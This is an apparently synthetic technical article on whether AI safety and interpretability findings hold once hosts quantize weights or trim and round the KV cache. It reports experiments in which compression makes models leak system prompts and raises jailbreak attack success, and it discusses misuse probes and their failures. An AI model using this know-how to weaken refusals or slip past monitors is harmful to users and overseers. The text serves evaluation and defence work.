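# Checking interpretability and safety findings under the settings a model is served with

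## The model that is tested and the model that is served

A large language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and needs software and hardware to run. Developers and outside researchers test models for safety by counting how often they refuse harmful requests. In interpretability research, they examine the numbers inside a model while it runs, looking for the computations behind its answers. Each study runs the model in one particular way, but companies that host models for users often run them differently because they have to answer many requests at once on expensive hardware.

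Suppose a laboratory tests a model with 16-bit weights, using software that keeps in memory all the data it needs about earlier text. The laboratory publishes a refusal rate and a study of internal features that respond to harmful requests. A host then rounds the weights to 8 bits, a routine step that halves the memory they need. When conversations grow long, the host also deletes some of the stored data about earlier text. Users still see the same model name. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that rounding produces a new artifact with different numerical behaviour under the old identity.

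The served configuration is everything besides the trained weights that determines how a model runs for users: number formats, cache policy, serving software, chat template and sampling settings. The evaluated configuration covers the same kinds of settings, as they were during a test or interpretability study. Outsiders can rarely compare the two because no provider publishes a full chain of custody, meaning a checkable link from a published evaluation to the system that answers users. Whether researchers should rerun their studies under the served configuration depends on how much the differences matter, and that depends in large part on what the software stores while a model runs.

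### Attention and the KV cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a vector, a list of numbers. Intermediate numbers like these are called activations. The attention step brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, using small units called attention heads that work in parallel within a layer.

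From each token's activation a head computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. It then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, give the standard formula:

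$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into shares. If a prompt opens with an instruction never to reveal a password, and a user asks for the password fifty pages later, the instruction can directly affect the answer only through the keys and values of its tokens.

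Those keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache, which the model reads instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. With 16-bit numbers, n tokens take up 4nHd bytes in each layer, because each of the layer's H key-value heads stores two vectors per token, and each vector has d numbers of two bytes. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights, has 32 layers, eight such heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, so each token takes up 131,072 bytes.

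Eight simultaneous 128,000-token requests need a total of 128 GB of cache on this model, eight times the size of its weights, according to Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *MosaicKV*. At a million tokens per request, the total is 1 TB. The larger Llama 4 Scout has 218 GB of weights, and *SAW-INT4* (2026) puts the cache for a single request at its maximum length of ten million tokens at roughly 1.8 TiB. Memory limits how many users one machine can serve, and reading the cache also takes time. Qiang and colleagues found that attention accounted for 84.7% of the time between generated tokens at a request length of 128,000 tokens and 97.9% at a million. Hosts therefore have strong reasons to shrink the cache as well as the weights.

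### What a host can change without retraining

| Change | What the host does | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight quantization | Stores the weights in fewer bits per number | The weights, and through them all activations, stored ones included |
| Cache quantization | Stores keys and values in fewer bits per number | Stored activations |
| Eviction | Deletes some tokens' entries from the KV cache | Stored activations |
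| Serving software | Runs the same weights on a different engine | Activations, by small rounding differences; sometimes the input too |
| Chat template | Wraps the user's text in different markers or instructions | The input, and so the stored activations |
| Sampling temperature | Makes the choice among likely next tokens more or less random | Only the output, though each chosen token becomes input for the next step |
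| Speculative decoding | Lets a small model draft tokens that the large one checks in batches | By design only the speed |

The simplest form of weight quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. The software finds the largest absolute value in a group of weights and spaces the grid so that it extends just far enough to include that value. An 8-bit grid has 127 steps on either side of zero, and a 4-bit grid has seven. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a weight of 0.26 becomes about 0.259 at 8 bits and 0.3 at 4 bits. More careful methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point format, has a grid that is finer near zero. Some schemes round activations as well as weights. Not every model is originally in a 16-bit format. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026)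 notes that DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, was pretrained in FP8. For that model, an 8-bit format need not differ from the original.

Cache quantization saves memory by storing every token at lower precision, while eviction removes some tokens and, in its plain form, leaves the rest exact. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) also describes a third option, merging less important entries into others. Hosts can combine all three. In the comparisons in *AnchorKV* (2026), a quantization method that stores the cache at 3.5 bits per number stayed close to the uncompressed cache, but it saves less than a factor of five over 16 bits. Eviction can save more because it isn't limited by how few bits can store a number. Its usual measure is the compression ratio, the share of cache entries evicted. A cache that keeps 25% of its entries has a ratio of 0.75,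 and a twentyfold saving by eviction alone requires a ratio of 0.95.

Everything then depends on which entries go. Chen and colleagues sort the rules, or eviction policies, by the information they use:

- Position. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a window of the most recent ones, and deletes what lies between. Content plays no part in the choice, so an instruction in the middle goes whatever it forbids.
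- Attention score. H2O keeps the tokens that have drawn the most attention in total so far. TOVA drops those with the lowest attention.
- Key size. K-Norm uses the length of each key vector as a cheap stand-in for attention, because long keys tend to draw little of it.

SnapKV uses both position and attention to select cache entries. It scores earlier tokens by how strongly the last few tokens of the prompt attend to them, and keeps the entries with the highest scores.

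Serving software can also change a model's results, even when the weights are the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference implementation, using identical 16-bit weights and the same type of graphics processor, and always taking the most likely next token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.47% on the reference and 61.87% on the engine Ollama. Much of that gap came from defaults that a user can correct. Ollama added its own start-of-text token to the prompt and penalized repeated words, and switching off the penalty alone raised the score by 11.67 points. Smaller differences remain after such corrections, because computers round after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which an engine adds the numbers. Occasionally this changes which of two nearly tied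 tokens the engine chooses, and the texts diverge from there.

A chat template is the set of markers that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. It often starts with a system prompt, which contains the host's standing instructions. Temperature takes effect after the model has assigned a probability to every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one. Higher settings raise the chance of unlikely tokens, and therefore of an unlikely answer to a harmful request. In speculative decoding, the standard rule for accepting or rejecting a drafted token preserves the large model's probabilities, apart from rounding. Looser rules that accept more drafts to increase speed change the output.

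### Tests, tools and safety cases

In a refusal test, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. To compare a compressed model with the reference configuration, they can take the requests that the model refuses in the reference configuration and calculate the share that the compressed model answers, called the refusal flip rate.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. According to Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, engineers typically accept a quantized model when its perplexity or benchmark accuracy stays close to the original's.

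A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. Probes take little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports that some probes now monitor for misuse in production, so a probe can be part of the served system as well as a research tool.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is called an SAE feature. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and try to give it a meaning, such as "requests about weapons".

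A circuit is a set of model components, often attention heads, that researchers claim produce a given behaviour. Their usual evidence comes from switching the components off and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Usage varies, though, and *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) uses "circuit heads" to mean the heads with the largest estimated contribution to a retrieval task. This is a weaker claim than a full account of how the model does the task.

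A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in the nuclear and railway industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. Because the argument is about a particular setting, its author has to show why any evidence from a different setting applies.

### Behaviour, mechanism and measurement

Whether a finding "survives" compression depends on what counts as survival, because compression can affect a finding in different ways. The model's behaviour may change, so that it answers a request it used to refuse. Its internal mechanism may change, whether or not its answers do. Or the measuring tool may stop working, because researchers fitted it to activations the served model no longer produces.

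The served model can behave differently inside from the one that was tested. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to 7 bits and found that perplexity improved by 5.65%. Yet 18.7% of the active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features no longer had a correlation above 0.9 with their original activity. A check on perplexity alone would have passed this model. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed and changed only the model, so the cause is unclear. The rounded model may compute something different, which would undermine an interpretability finding. Or it may compute the same thing along slightly shifted directions that the old autoencoder captures poorly, which might call only for a new autoencoder.

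One internal measure can also stay steady while a related one changes, so checking only the first can miss the change. In *Silent Alarm* (2026), 4-bit quantization barely changed how well a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones, but it shifted the model's measured willingness to comply and reduced the overall safety margin.

Khatri distinguishes three outcomes of a numerical change for probes. The change is benign if the activations change but no decision does. It has behavioural consequences if the model picks another token, because the probe then has different text to read from that point on. It is a validity failure if the number format cannot represent the activations at all, as happened to Gemma-3-4B in one 16-bit format. In Khatri's experiments with batch size and number format, 0.076% of probe verdicts changed at the end of the prompt, where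 the text was identical, compared with 12.9% where the generated text had diverged. The probe itself was sound in both situations, but a host relying on it would still see verdicts change.

### The dispute over rerunning

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of measurements, holds that a result describes only the configuration in which it was measured: the checkpoint (one saved set of weights), workload, software version, precision, hardware and traffic pattern. In one example, a model scored 0.08% on GSM8K when the software cut its answers off after eight tokens and 93.18% when it allowed 1,024, on the same weights. Nobody would serve a model with the shorter limit, and Verma concedes that the size of the effect is unusual. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) gives an example closer to safety practice. It reports quantized models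 that passed a check on general quality, and sometimes improved on it, but refused far less often. It recommends running quality and safety tests side by side and not substituting one for the other.

The opposing view is that serving optimizations are near-lossless, and considerable data supports it. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They call FP8 effectively lossless. On one standard suite of academic tests, the 8-bit models kept on average 99.75% of the original score and the 4-bit models 99.36%. On a harder suite, every quantized model kept at least 96%. If differences are that small, a full rerun will mostly measure noise. Rerunning everything also takes time. A host with three weight formats, four cache policies and two engines has 24 combinations, and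 an evaluator who repeats every test on each of them has no time left for new tests. Kurtić and colleagues do not argue that reruns waste effort, but that conclusion is reasonable if accuracy is a good guide to safety.

That condition is the weak point because their benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, coding and instruction following, but not refusals. An average score can stay the same while the model switches between refusing and complying on a few dangerous requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that an earlier FP8 variant occasionally produced corrupted responses despite strong benchmark results. Meta's engineers therefore compared the scores that a separate rating model gave to 100,000 responses in each format, and the paper describes the effect of FP8 on responses as negligible.

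The configuration-bound view is also hard to defend in its strict form, because it would rule out any inference from one setting to another, and some findings clearly do carry over. Nearly all the verdicts from Khatri's probes stayed the same when the text was the same, and 99.1% of the active Gemma features in Duan's study survived at 8 bits. The near-lossless view is strongest for mild weight quantization.

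Kurtić and colleagues did not test cache eviction. Chen and colleagues doubt developers' claims that it causes negligible loss, because the usual benchmarks give the model a single instruction, whereas a real system prompt contains several. It is uncertain how many users such losses affect. *SAW-INT4* finds that many published cache compression methods fit poorly into real serving systems, so hosts may evict less than the research suggests.

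## What the mathematics predicts when a cache is trimmed or rounded

For a single attention head, simple algebra gives the exact change in output when a host evicts part of the cache. It also shows how tokens that receive little attention can still affect the output. The effect on a whole model is harder to derive because each layer's output feeds into the next.

### Evicting tokens from one head

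An attention head turns scores into shares by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. In *ResKV*, Zhan, Chen and Shang (2026) write the head's output as a single fraction. The numerator is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponentiated score, and the denominator is the sum of the exponentiated scores. Evicting tokens removes their terms from both sums, so the shares of the kept tokens all grow by the same factor and again sum to one.

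Let b be the evicted attention mass, meaning the total share of attention that the current token would have given to the evicted tokens. The kept average is the attention-weighted average of the values that remain, and the evicted average is the same quantity for the values that the host deleted. Kang and Yoo (2026), in *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, use this exact decomposition:

$$\text{full output}=(1-b)\times\text{kept average}+b\times\text{evicted average}$$

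After eviction the head outputs the kept average alone. Subtracting the full output from it gives the error:

$$\text{shift}=b\times(\text{kept average}-\text{evicted average})$$

For one number in the output vector, suppose the evicted tokens receive a tenth of the attention (b = 0.1), the kept average is 1 and the evicted average is −9. The full output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, while the trimmed output is 1. If the model refuses a request only when this number is below 0.5, evicting those tokens removes the refusal.

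If the evicted average were also 1, the output would stay at 1 even with b at 0.9. That can happen when a document repeats itself and the host deletes the repetitions. Eviction policies that rank tokens by attention, such as H2O and TOVA, are designed to keep b small, but they don't account for the other factor in the shift, which is the difference between the evicted and kept averages.

Keeping b small is still worthwhile because *ForesightKV* (2026) proves that the error is at most proportional to b if no value vector is longer than some limit C. Neither average can then be longer than C, so the shift is at most 2bC. In the example, b is 0.1 and C is at least 9, so this bound is at least 1.8. An attention-based policy is therefore safe for a given head and query when b is tiny, but the bound is weak at b = 0.1 if some value vectors are long.

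Zhan and colleagues point out that b may not be small even if each evicted token receives only a small share of the attention. For example, a thousand evicted tokens that each receive 0.01% of the attention together receive 10% of it.

Before deleting anything, a host can compute the shift directly. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, give the formula for removing one token with attention share a and value v from a head whose full output is o:

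$$\text{shift}=\frac{a}{1-a}\,(o-v)$$

With a = 0.1, o = 0 and v = −9, the shift is again 1. *DropKV* (2026) extends the result to sets of tokens and notes that all the quantities needed are available before the eviction decision. But they are available only for queries the model has already computed, because b and the two averages depend on the query.

An instruction never to reveal a password may draw almost no attention until a user asks for the password. *RefineKV* (2026) reports that an individual query needed only 17.6% of the cache to cover 90% of its attention, but that different queries together needed 96.4% of the cache. No small fixed selection of entries can therefore cover all of these queries, although a small cache can serve any one of them well.

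### Why a host cannot compute the error afterwards

Once the host has deleted the evicted values, it can no longer calculate their average. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) turns this into a theorem about policies that choose tokens by fixed rules and without looking at their values. In any cache, adding the same large vector to every value that such a policy will evict doesn't change its choice, so the retained keys, values and scores and the trimmed output all stay the same. The full output, however, moves by b times the added vector. Any error estimate based on the retained data is therefore the same with or without the added vector, while the true errors can differ by any amount.

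Xie and Alanwar also produced the effect in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by shuffling the evicted values among the evicted tokens. Across six shuffles, the error ranged from 0.014 to 0.898, while every statistic of the retained cache stayed bit-for-bit identical. Policies that take the size of each value into account have the same problem, because rotating a vector changes its direction but not its length.

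This is a worst-case result because it allows arbitrary values, whereas a trained model produces values with regularities that a monitor might exploit. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on texts of 16,000 tokens, the model's confidence was a fair warning sign. When an answer that eviction had spoiled was compared with one that it had not, confidence was lower for the spoiled answer about 81% of the time. But confidence was no better than chance at separating failures that eviction caused from failures that the model would have made anyway. In one thirty-turn conversation, a model with 15% of its cache invented an office wifi password at 97.7% confidence.

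Their remedy is to evict tokens partly at random. The host always keeps the highest-scoring tokens, and keeps each of the others with a probability that it records. A token that had a one-in-ten chance of being kept counts ten times, to stand in for similar tokens that the host deleted. The spread among the randomly kept tokens is used to estimate the error, just as a pollster uses a sample to estimate a margin of error. In 12,096 measurements on the same small model, an upper limit calculated this way was at least as large as the true error about 97% of the time. The limit was loose, with a median about three times the median error when the host kept a quarter of the cache.

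The same study confirms that timing matters. When the question was available before eviction and the host kept a quarter of the cache, eviction spoiled 6.2% of the answers that were correct with the full cache. When eviction came first, it spoiled 40–58% on the same tasks. An evaluator who wants to find the damage should therefore place an instruction early, let the host trim the cache, and only then send the request the instruction applies to. A test that puts the instruction and the request together at the end of the prompt is likely to miss the damage.

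### From one head to the whole model

The formula for the shift holds the queries, keys and values at a layer fixed. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* and treat the responses of later layers as approximation error. The condition holds at the lowest layer, where the current token's query comes straight from the token. The head's shifted output goes into the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result. So from the second layer on, the model computes the current token's query, key and value from a slightly wrong vector. It stores the new key and value in the cache, where later tokens will read them.

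Errors from different heads can cancel. If one head shifts a number in the residual stream by +1 and another shifts it by −1, the next layer receives the correct number. If both shift it by +1, the error doubles. Later layers can also shrink or enlarge an error. *SpectrumKV* (2026) derives an upper limit on error in which every subsequent layer multiplies an early error, so the limit allows errors in early layers to grow the most. It doesn't show that a typical error grows at all.

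Measurements suggest that error often grows through the layers, but that the growth is hard to predict from the local error. In *KVSculpt* (2026), which compressed the cache by fitting a smaller set of keys and values, the mean squared error in the activations grew 220-fold from the first layer to the last on easy texts and up to 5,800-fold on hard ones (roughly 15-fold and 76-fold in root mean squared error). One text had 2.4 times as much error per layer as a second text, but the second text's final predictions moved 14 times as far from those of the full cache.

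Hwang and colleagues tested more directly how much each step of the derivation helps. They evicted many sets of entries from Llama-3.1-8B's cache, measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, and checked whether scores that take less compute ranked the sets in the same order. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the attention that SnapKV assigned to the evicted entries scored 0.45. Error in the attention output, which also takes the values into account, scored 0.53, so it only partly predicts the effect on the model's output. Their own estimate, which carries the shifts of all layers through to the next-token probabilities, scored 0.77.

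Kang and Yoo found a similar gap when they tried to repair a trimmed cache. One repair added averages of the evicted entries, which restored 35.7% of the missing attention mass, but the score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, fell by 0.48 points. The averages drew attention much as the evicted tokens had, without preserving the details of those tokens.

Errors also build up over the length of an answer. In an example in *VeriCache* (2026), a cache compressed to a quarter of its size gave each token of the full-cache answer about 98% of its original probability. Over 250 tokens these small losses multiply, making the compressed model about 400 times less likely to produce the same text. A comparison of single next-token predictions can therefore look nearly perfect even when complete answers diverge. The different answers aren't necessarily worse, since a model can refuse in many different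 words.

### Rounding with a shared scale

When a host rounds the cache instead of trimming it, the error depends on the spacing of the grid of values it rounds to. A channel is one position in a key or value vector, and its range is the difference between its largest and smallest values across tokens. A few channels, called outliers, have far larger ranges than the rest. If the host uses one scale for a whole layer, the grid has to span the range of the widest channel.

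Suppose the widest channel has a range of 30 and the host stores 4 bits per number. Four bits give 16 levels with 15 steps between them, so each step is 30/15 = 2. (The symmetric grid described earlier leaves one level unused.) In a channel that runs from −0.5 to 0.5, every value then rounds to zero, and the head can no longer use that channel to tell tokens apart. With its own scale, the same channel would have steps of 1/15, or about 0.07, and would keep nearly all its detail.

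Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, apply this to refusals. Let S be the set of channels that matter for safety, and R the largest range of any channel in the layer. Their channel-geometry bound gives the share of the squared rounding error in the safety channels that disappears when each channel gets its own scale:

$$\text{share removed}=1-\frac{\text{mean of the squared ranges in }S}{R^2}$$

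If the narrow channel in the example is the only safety channel, the share removed by separate scales is 1 − 1²/30² = 1 − 1/900, or about 99.9%. If the outlier is also a safety channel, the mean squared range rises to 450.5 and the share falls to about 50%. If every safety channel has at least 90% of the maximum range, separate scales remove at most 19%.

The bound is actually an equality, and it depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the average squared rounding error is the squared step divided by twelve. This is a good approximation when a channel's values spread over many steps, but the narrow channel in the example covers only half a step. The approximation gives 0.33 for this channel. If the channel's values are evenly spread, the actual average is between 0.08 and 0.58, depending on where they fall on the grid. The conclusion still holds in this case, because a separate scale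 removes more than 99% of the error even when that error is only 0.08.

The number of bits cancels out of the formula, so the bound cannot predict the precision at which a model stops refusing. The bound also describes error in the cache, so applying it to refusals requires assuming that more error in the safety channels means fewer refusals. Xu and colleagues base a practical test on the idea, comparing how many refusals a model loses with shared scales and with separate ones. They report that the test predicted which kind of repair would help, but was less reliable at predicting how much it would help.

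Hosts often use finer scales than one per layer. With one scale per token, an outlier makes rounding coarser only for its own token, though it still sets the step size for all of that token's other channels. Rounding the last layer's cache in Qwen-2.5-7B flipped more than half of the model's refusals with a shared scale and none with a scale per token. Researchers reporting a finding about cache quantization should therefore name the scaling scheme as well as the number of bits.

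Keys and values also respond differently to rounding. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) splits the output error into a part from the values and a part from the keys. Rounding the values adds small errors to the numbers that the head averages, and these errors partly cancel. Rounding the keys changes the scores, and therefore the attention shares. If two tokens have equal scores and rounding raises one by 1, the shares go from 50–50 to about 73–27. An equal error in every score has no effect, because the shares depend only on differences between scores.

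This makes keys the natural thing to check first. Xu and colleagues found that rounding keys alone caused most of the lost refusals in eight of their nine main models. The exponential is only part of the reason, because the keys also had 4 to 87 times the squared rounding error of the values.

As with eviction, an error in one layer carries over to the next, and *KVarN* (2026) points out that rounding during generation adds a new error at every layer. But rounding more layers does not always remove more refusals. Mixtral-8x7B lost 81.2% of its refusals when Xu and colleagues rounded the first 20 layers to 3 bits, but 68.8% when they rounded all 32. They suggest that the later layers partly compensate. Alternatively, the extra error may have garbled some harmful answers, which their automatic classifier then counted as refusals, as they found it had done in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B.

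### Why perplexity can miss lost refusals

Xu and colleagues also suggest why some models refuse less often even though their perplexity stays good. Mistral-7B, for example, lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They argue that perplexity reflects the quality of the whole activation vector, whereas refusal may depend on a few directions within it. If the signal in those directions is weak, noise that barely affects the whole vector can drown it out.

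The argument compares signal-to-noise ratios. The energy of a vector is its squared length. Let α be the energy per dimension in the refusal directions, divided by the average energy per dimension in the whole vector. If rounding adds the same amount of noise in every direction, then

$$\text{signal-to-noise in the refusal directions}=\alpha\times\text{signal-to-noise overall}$$

A vector with 1,000 dimensions and an average energy of 1 in each has 100 times the energy of noise that adds 0.01 per dimension. If the vector's energy along a refusal direction is only 0.01, that direction has an α of 0.01, and the signal along it is only as strong as the noise.

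The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on how small α is. Refusal could depend on a single direction that is no more vulnerable than the rest, since a direction with average energy has α = 1. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that refusal depends on few directions, but they do not measure α. They suppose that it lies between 0.001 and 0.01 because this would account for the gap they observed between perplexity and refusals. Their abstract nonetheless presents safety features as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise, which is more than the derivation establishes.

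The noise must also average zero, have the same size in every direction and be uncorrelated between directions. Equal size is plausible when all channels share one scale, because they then have the same step, but this assumption fails when each channel has its own scale. The link to perplexity is also approximate, because some directions affect the model's predictions far more than others.

In a related model, the same researchers assume that a language model refuses a request when its internal refusal signal exceeds a threshold. The margin is the distance by which the signal exceeds the threshold, and rounding adds random noise to the signal. When the margin is twice the typical size of the noise, a refusal has a 2.3% chance of becoming an answer. Going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the number of rounding steps from 15 to 7, which roughly doubles the noise and raises that chance to about 17%.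 If many requests have similar margins, a language model can lose few refusals at one precision and a large share at the next lower one.

However, this noise model cannot explain the worst results, the flip rates above 90% that Xu and colleagues measured in some configurations. Noise that averages zero pushes the signal up as often as down, so a request that starts above the threshold always has less than an even chance of ending below it. In those configurations, rounding must have either pushed activations consistently towards compliance or disrupted the language model in some way that small random noise does not describe.

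The derivations are most useful to an evaluator as a guide to where to test: instructions the model has to use long after reading them, keys stored with a shared scale, and requests the model only narrowly refuses. They don't predict how often a model will fail, because that depends on how far evicted values differ from kept ones in real conversations and how close real requests come to the refusal threshold. Both have to be measured in experiments on particular models.

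## Experiments on refusals and instructions with a compressed cache

A host reuses the same system prompt for every request to a service, so it can trim that prompt's cache once and keep the result, but it must choose which entries to delete before it knows what users will ask. Chen and colleagues tested how well models still follow the instructions in such a prompt after trimming. They ran Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B under five eviction policies: StreamingLLM, SnapKV, TOVA, H2O and K-Norm. The instructions came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as the language of the answer.

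### How a model loses one instruction and keeps another

Different kinds of instruction failed at different rates. In prompts with several instructions, Llama3 under StreamingLLM almost always followed the language requirement at low compression ratios, but its success rate dropped quickly as the ratio rose. Other requirements were still followed at higher ratios, so an average over all requirements would obscure this drop.

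Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to two causes. First, some instructions depend on very few tokens. If a prompt asks for an answer in French and the host evicts the entry for "French", little else in the cache can replace it. The second cause is eviction bias, where a policy deletes a larger share of one instruction than of another. Accuracy fell earlier in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with only one, as expected under eviction bias. That comparison is weak evidence on its own because the two groups contain different prompts.

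A further experiment measured the bias directly. The researchers built system prompts by combining a task instruction from IFEval with a confidentiality instruction that told the model to refuse any request to reveal its instructions. They asked the model either to do the task or to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage with ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the task instruction's words that reappear in the answer in the same order.

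With the confidentiality instruction first, the models generally kept doing the task well at high compression ratios, but leakage rose sharply. StreamingLLM's eviction policy shows how this can happen. If each instruction is 100 tokens long and the host evicts half of the 200 cache entries, the policy keeps the first four tokens and the last 96. The model then loses 96 tokens of the confidentiality instruction but only four of the task instruction.

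If the host evicts 90% of the entries, only 20 remain, and 16 of them belong to the task instruction. The confidentiality rule is still missing, but the model can't repeat the task instruction either, because most of that is gone too. Chen and colleagues likewise found that leakage rose with the compression ratio and then fell at very high ratios. A host that tests only one mild ratio and one extreme ratio can therefore miss the range in which the model leaks most.

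SnapKV favoured the later instruction because it scores tokens using the last few tokens of the prompt, which belong to that instruction. H2O also favoured the later instruction. SnapKV and StreamingLLM had the strongest bias and were the most likely to leak the prompt. TOVA tended to keep the confidentiality instruction wherever it appeared, perhaps because that instruction was forcefully worded. K-Norm came closest to evicting the two instructions evenly, but it did badly on both measures because it evicted the wrong tokens from each.

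Putting the confidentiality instruction last doesn't solve the problem. With that order, the models' performance on the task fell quickly as the compression ratio rose. The effects of the two orders were not symmetric, and their size depended on the compression policy and the model.

### Evicting evenly

Chen and colleagues proposed fair eviction, which gives each instruction a share of the cache proportional to its length and then applies the usual policy within each share. In the example above, each instruction would keep about 50 of its 100 tokens. They also tried whitelisting, in which a person marks words that the policy may never evict. They marked the words that forbade disclosure and those that prescribed the model's reply, and evicted more of the other tokens to make room.

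A remedy's score is half the gain in task accuracy plus half the drop in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7. A remedy that left accuracy unchanged and cut leakage by 0.4 would score 0.2. Under StreamingLLM, fair eviction scored 0.22 on Llama3 and 0.18 on Qwen2.5. Under SnapKV, it scored about 0.05 on both models. Under the other three policies, it scored between 0.006 and 0.025 across the two models, and in four of those six cases the stated uncertainty was larger than the score. Fair eviction therefore mainly helps policies with a strong positional bias. Whitelisting sometimes scored higher, for instance 0.11 against 0.02 for Qwen2.5 under H2O, but it requires knowing in advance which words matter.

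Both remedies also require software that can identify where each instruction begins and ends, which is easy in a system prompt the host wrote but much harder in a long conversation. The experiments didn't test long conversations, since the researchers evicted cache entries only from the fixed prompt and never while the model was writing. They also tested longer prompts from LongBench. Results were similar at 1,000 to 2,000 words, but at 3,000 to 4,000 words the confidentiality instruction failed even with the full cache, so eviction could not weaken it further.

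### Attacks on a model with a trimmed cache

Helping with a dangerous request is usually more serious than leaking a system prompt, and *AnchorKV* reports an experiment on this failure. Ni and Lao ran an automated attack called AdvPrompter against Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. They compared the full cache with a compressor called FastKV at a retention rate of 25%. With FastKV, the early layers process every token, but only the tokens with the highest attention-based scores go on to the later layers, which reduces computation as well as memory.

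The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. When the attack used Llama-3.1-8B itself to prepare its prompts, compression raised the average rate over ten random seeds from 0.440 to 0.506. When it used a different model, Mistral-NeMo, the average more than doubled, from 0.299 to 0.632, and the results with and without compression barely overlapped. The same compressor lowered Llama's average score on LongBench by only about 3%, from 49.23 to 47.64, so a host that relied on this benchmark would miss the increase in attack success.

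Ni and Lao offer two explanations, neither of which they tested separately:

- Refusal-evidence dilution. The attacker's wording draws attention away from the harmful part of the request, so the policy evicts the harmful part. The later layers then lack the evidence that would have triggered a refusal.
- Template-mode regression. The policy evicts the specific content of a request but keeps general phrases, such as appeals for help. The model falls back on stock safety text that has nothing to do with the question.

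Template-mode regression could explain useless answers, but it doesn't fit the rise in attack success, because stock refusals would make attacks fail more often. Dilution fits that rise better, but it is hard to reconcile with the remedy the same paper proposes.

The remedy, also called AnchorKV, starts from the keys at one middle layer. The researchers averaged these keys over harmful prompts, then subtracted the average over harmless prompts with similar wording to get a direction in key space that points towards harmful content. This direction separated new prompts of the same two kinds almost perfectly. The method lowers the retention score of tokens whose keys point in that direction, so the policy is more likely to evict them. It exempts the first four tokens and the 30% with the highest original scores.

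The researchers varied the strength of this penalty, using the attack prepared on Mistral-NeMo and a single random seed:

| Penalty strength | Attack success rate | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

A moderate penalty evicts more of the tokens that look harmful, and the attack success rate fell by about four fifths. If the model had stopped refusing because it lost those tokens, the penalty should have raised the rate. One possibility is that a model can't answer a harmful request once the harmful part is missing. *AnchorKV* describes an earlier defence, RobustKV, that works this way by evicting the tokens with the least attention. Eviction could thus remove either the reason to refuse or the information needed to comply. Which of them it removes first may depend on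 the policy, much as leakage depended on which instruction disappeared first.

With a very strong penalty of 300, the attack succeeded more often than with no penalty. The researchers suggest that a penalty this strong overrides the ranking of tokens by importance, so the remaining tokens no longer represent the prompt.

Another possibility is that some of the 0.78 consists of useless answers. An attack counted as successful whenever the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. An irrelevant or garbled answer therefore counted as a success, and a stock apology counted as a refusal even if the model had misunderstood the request. The same doubt applies less strongly to the rise from 0.299 to 0.632, because FastKV alone left the model's general abilities nearly intact.

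### Refusals with a rounded cache

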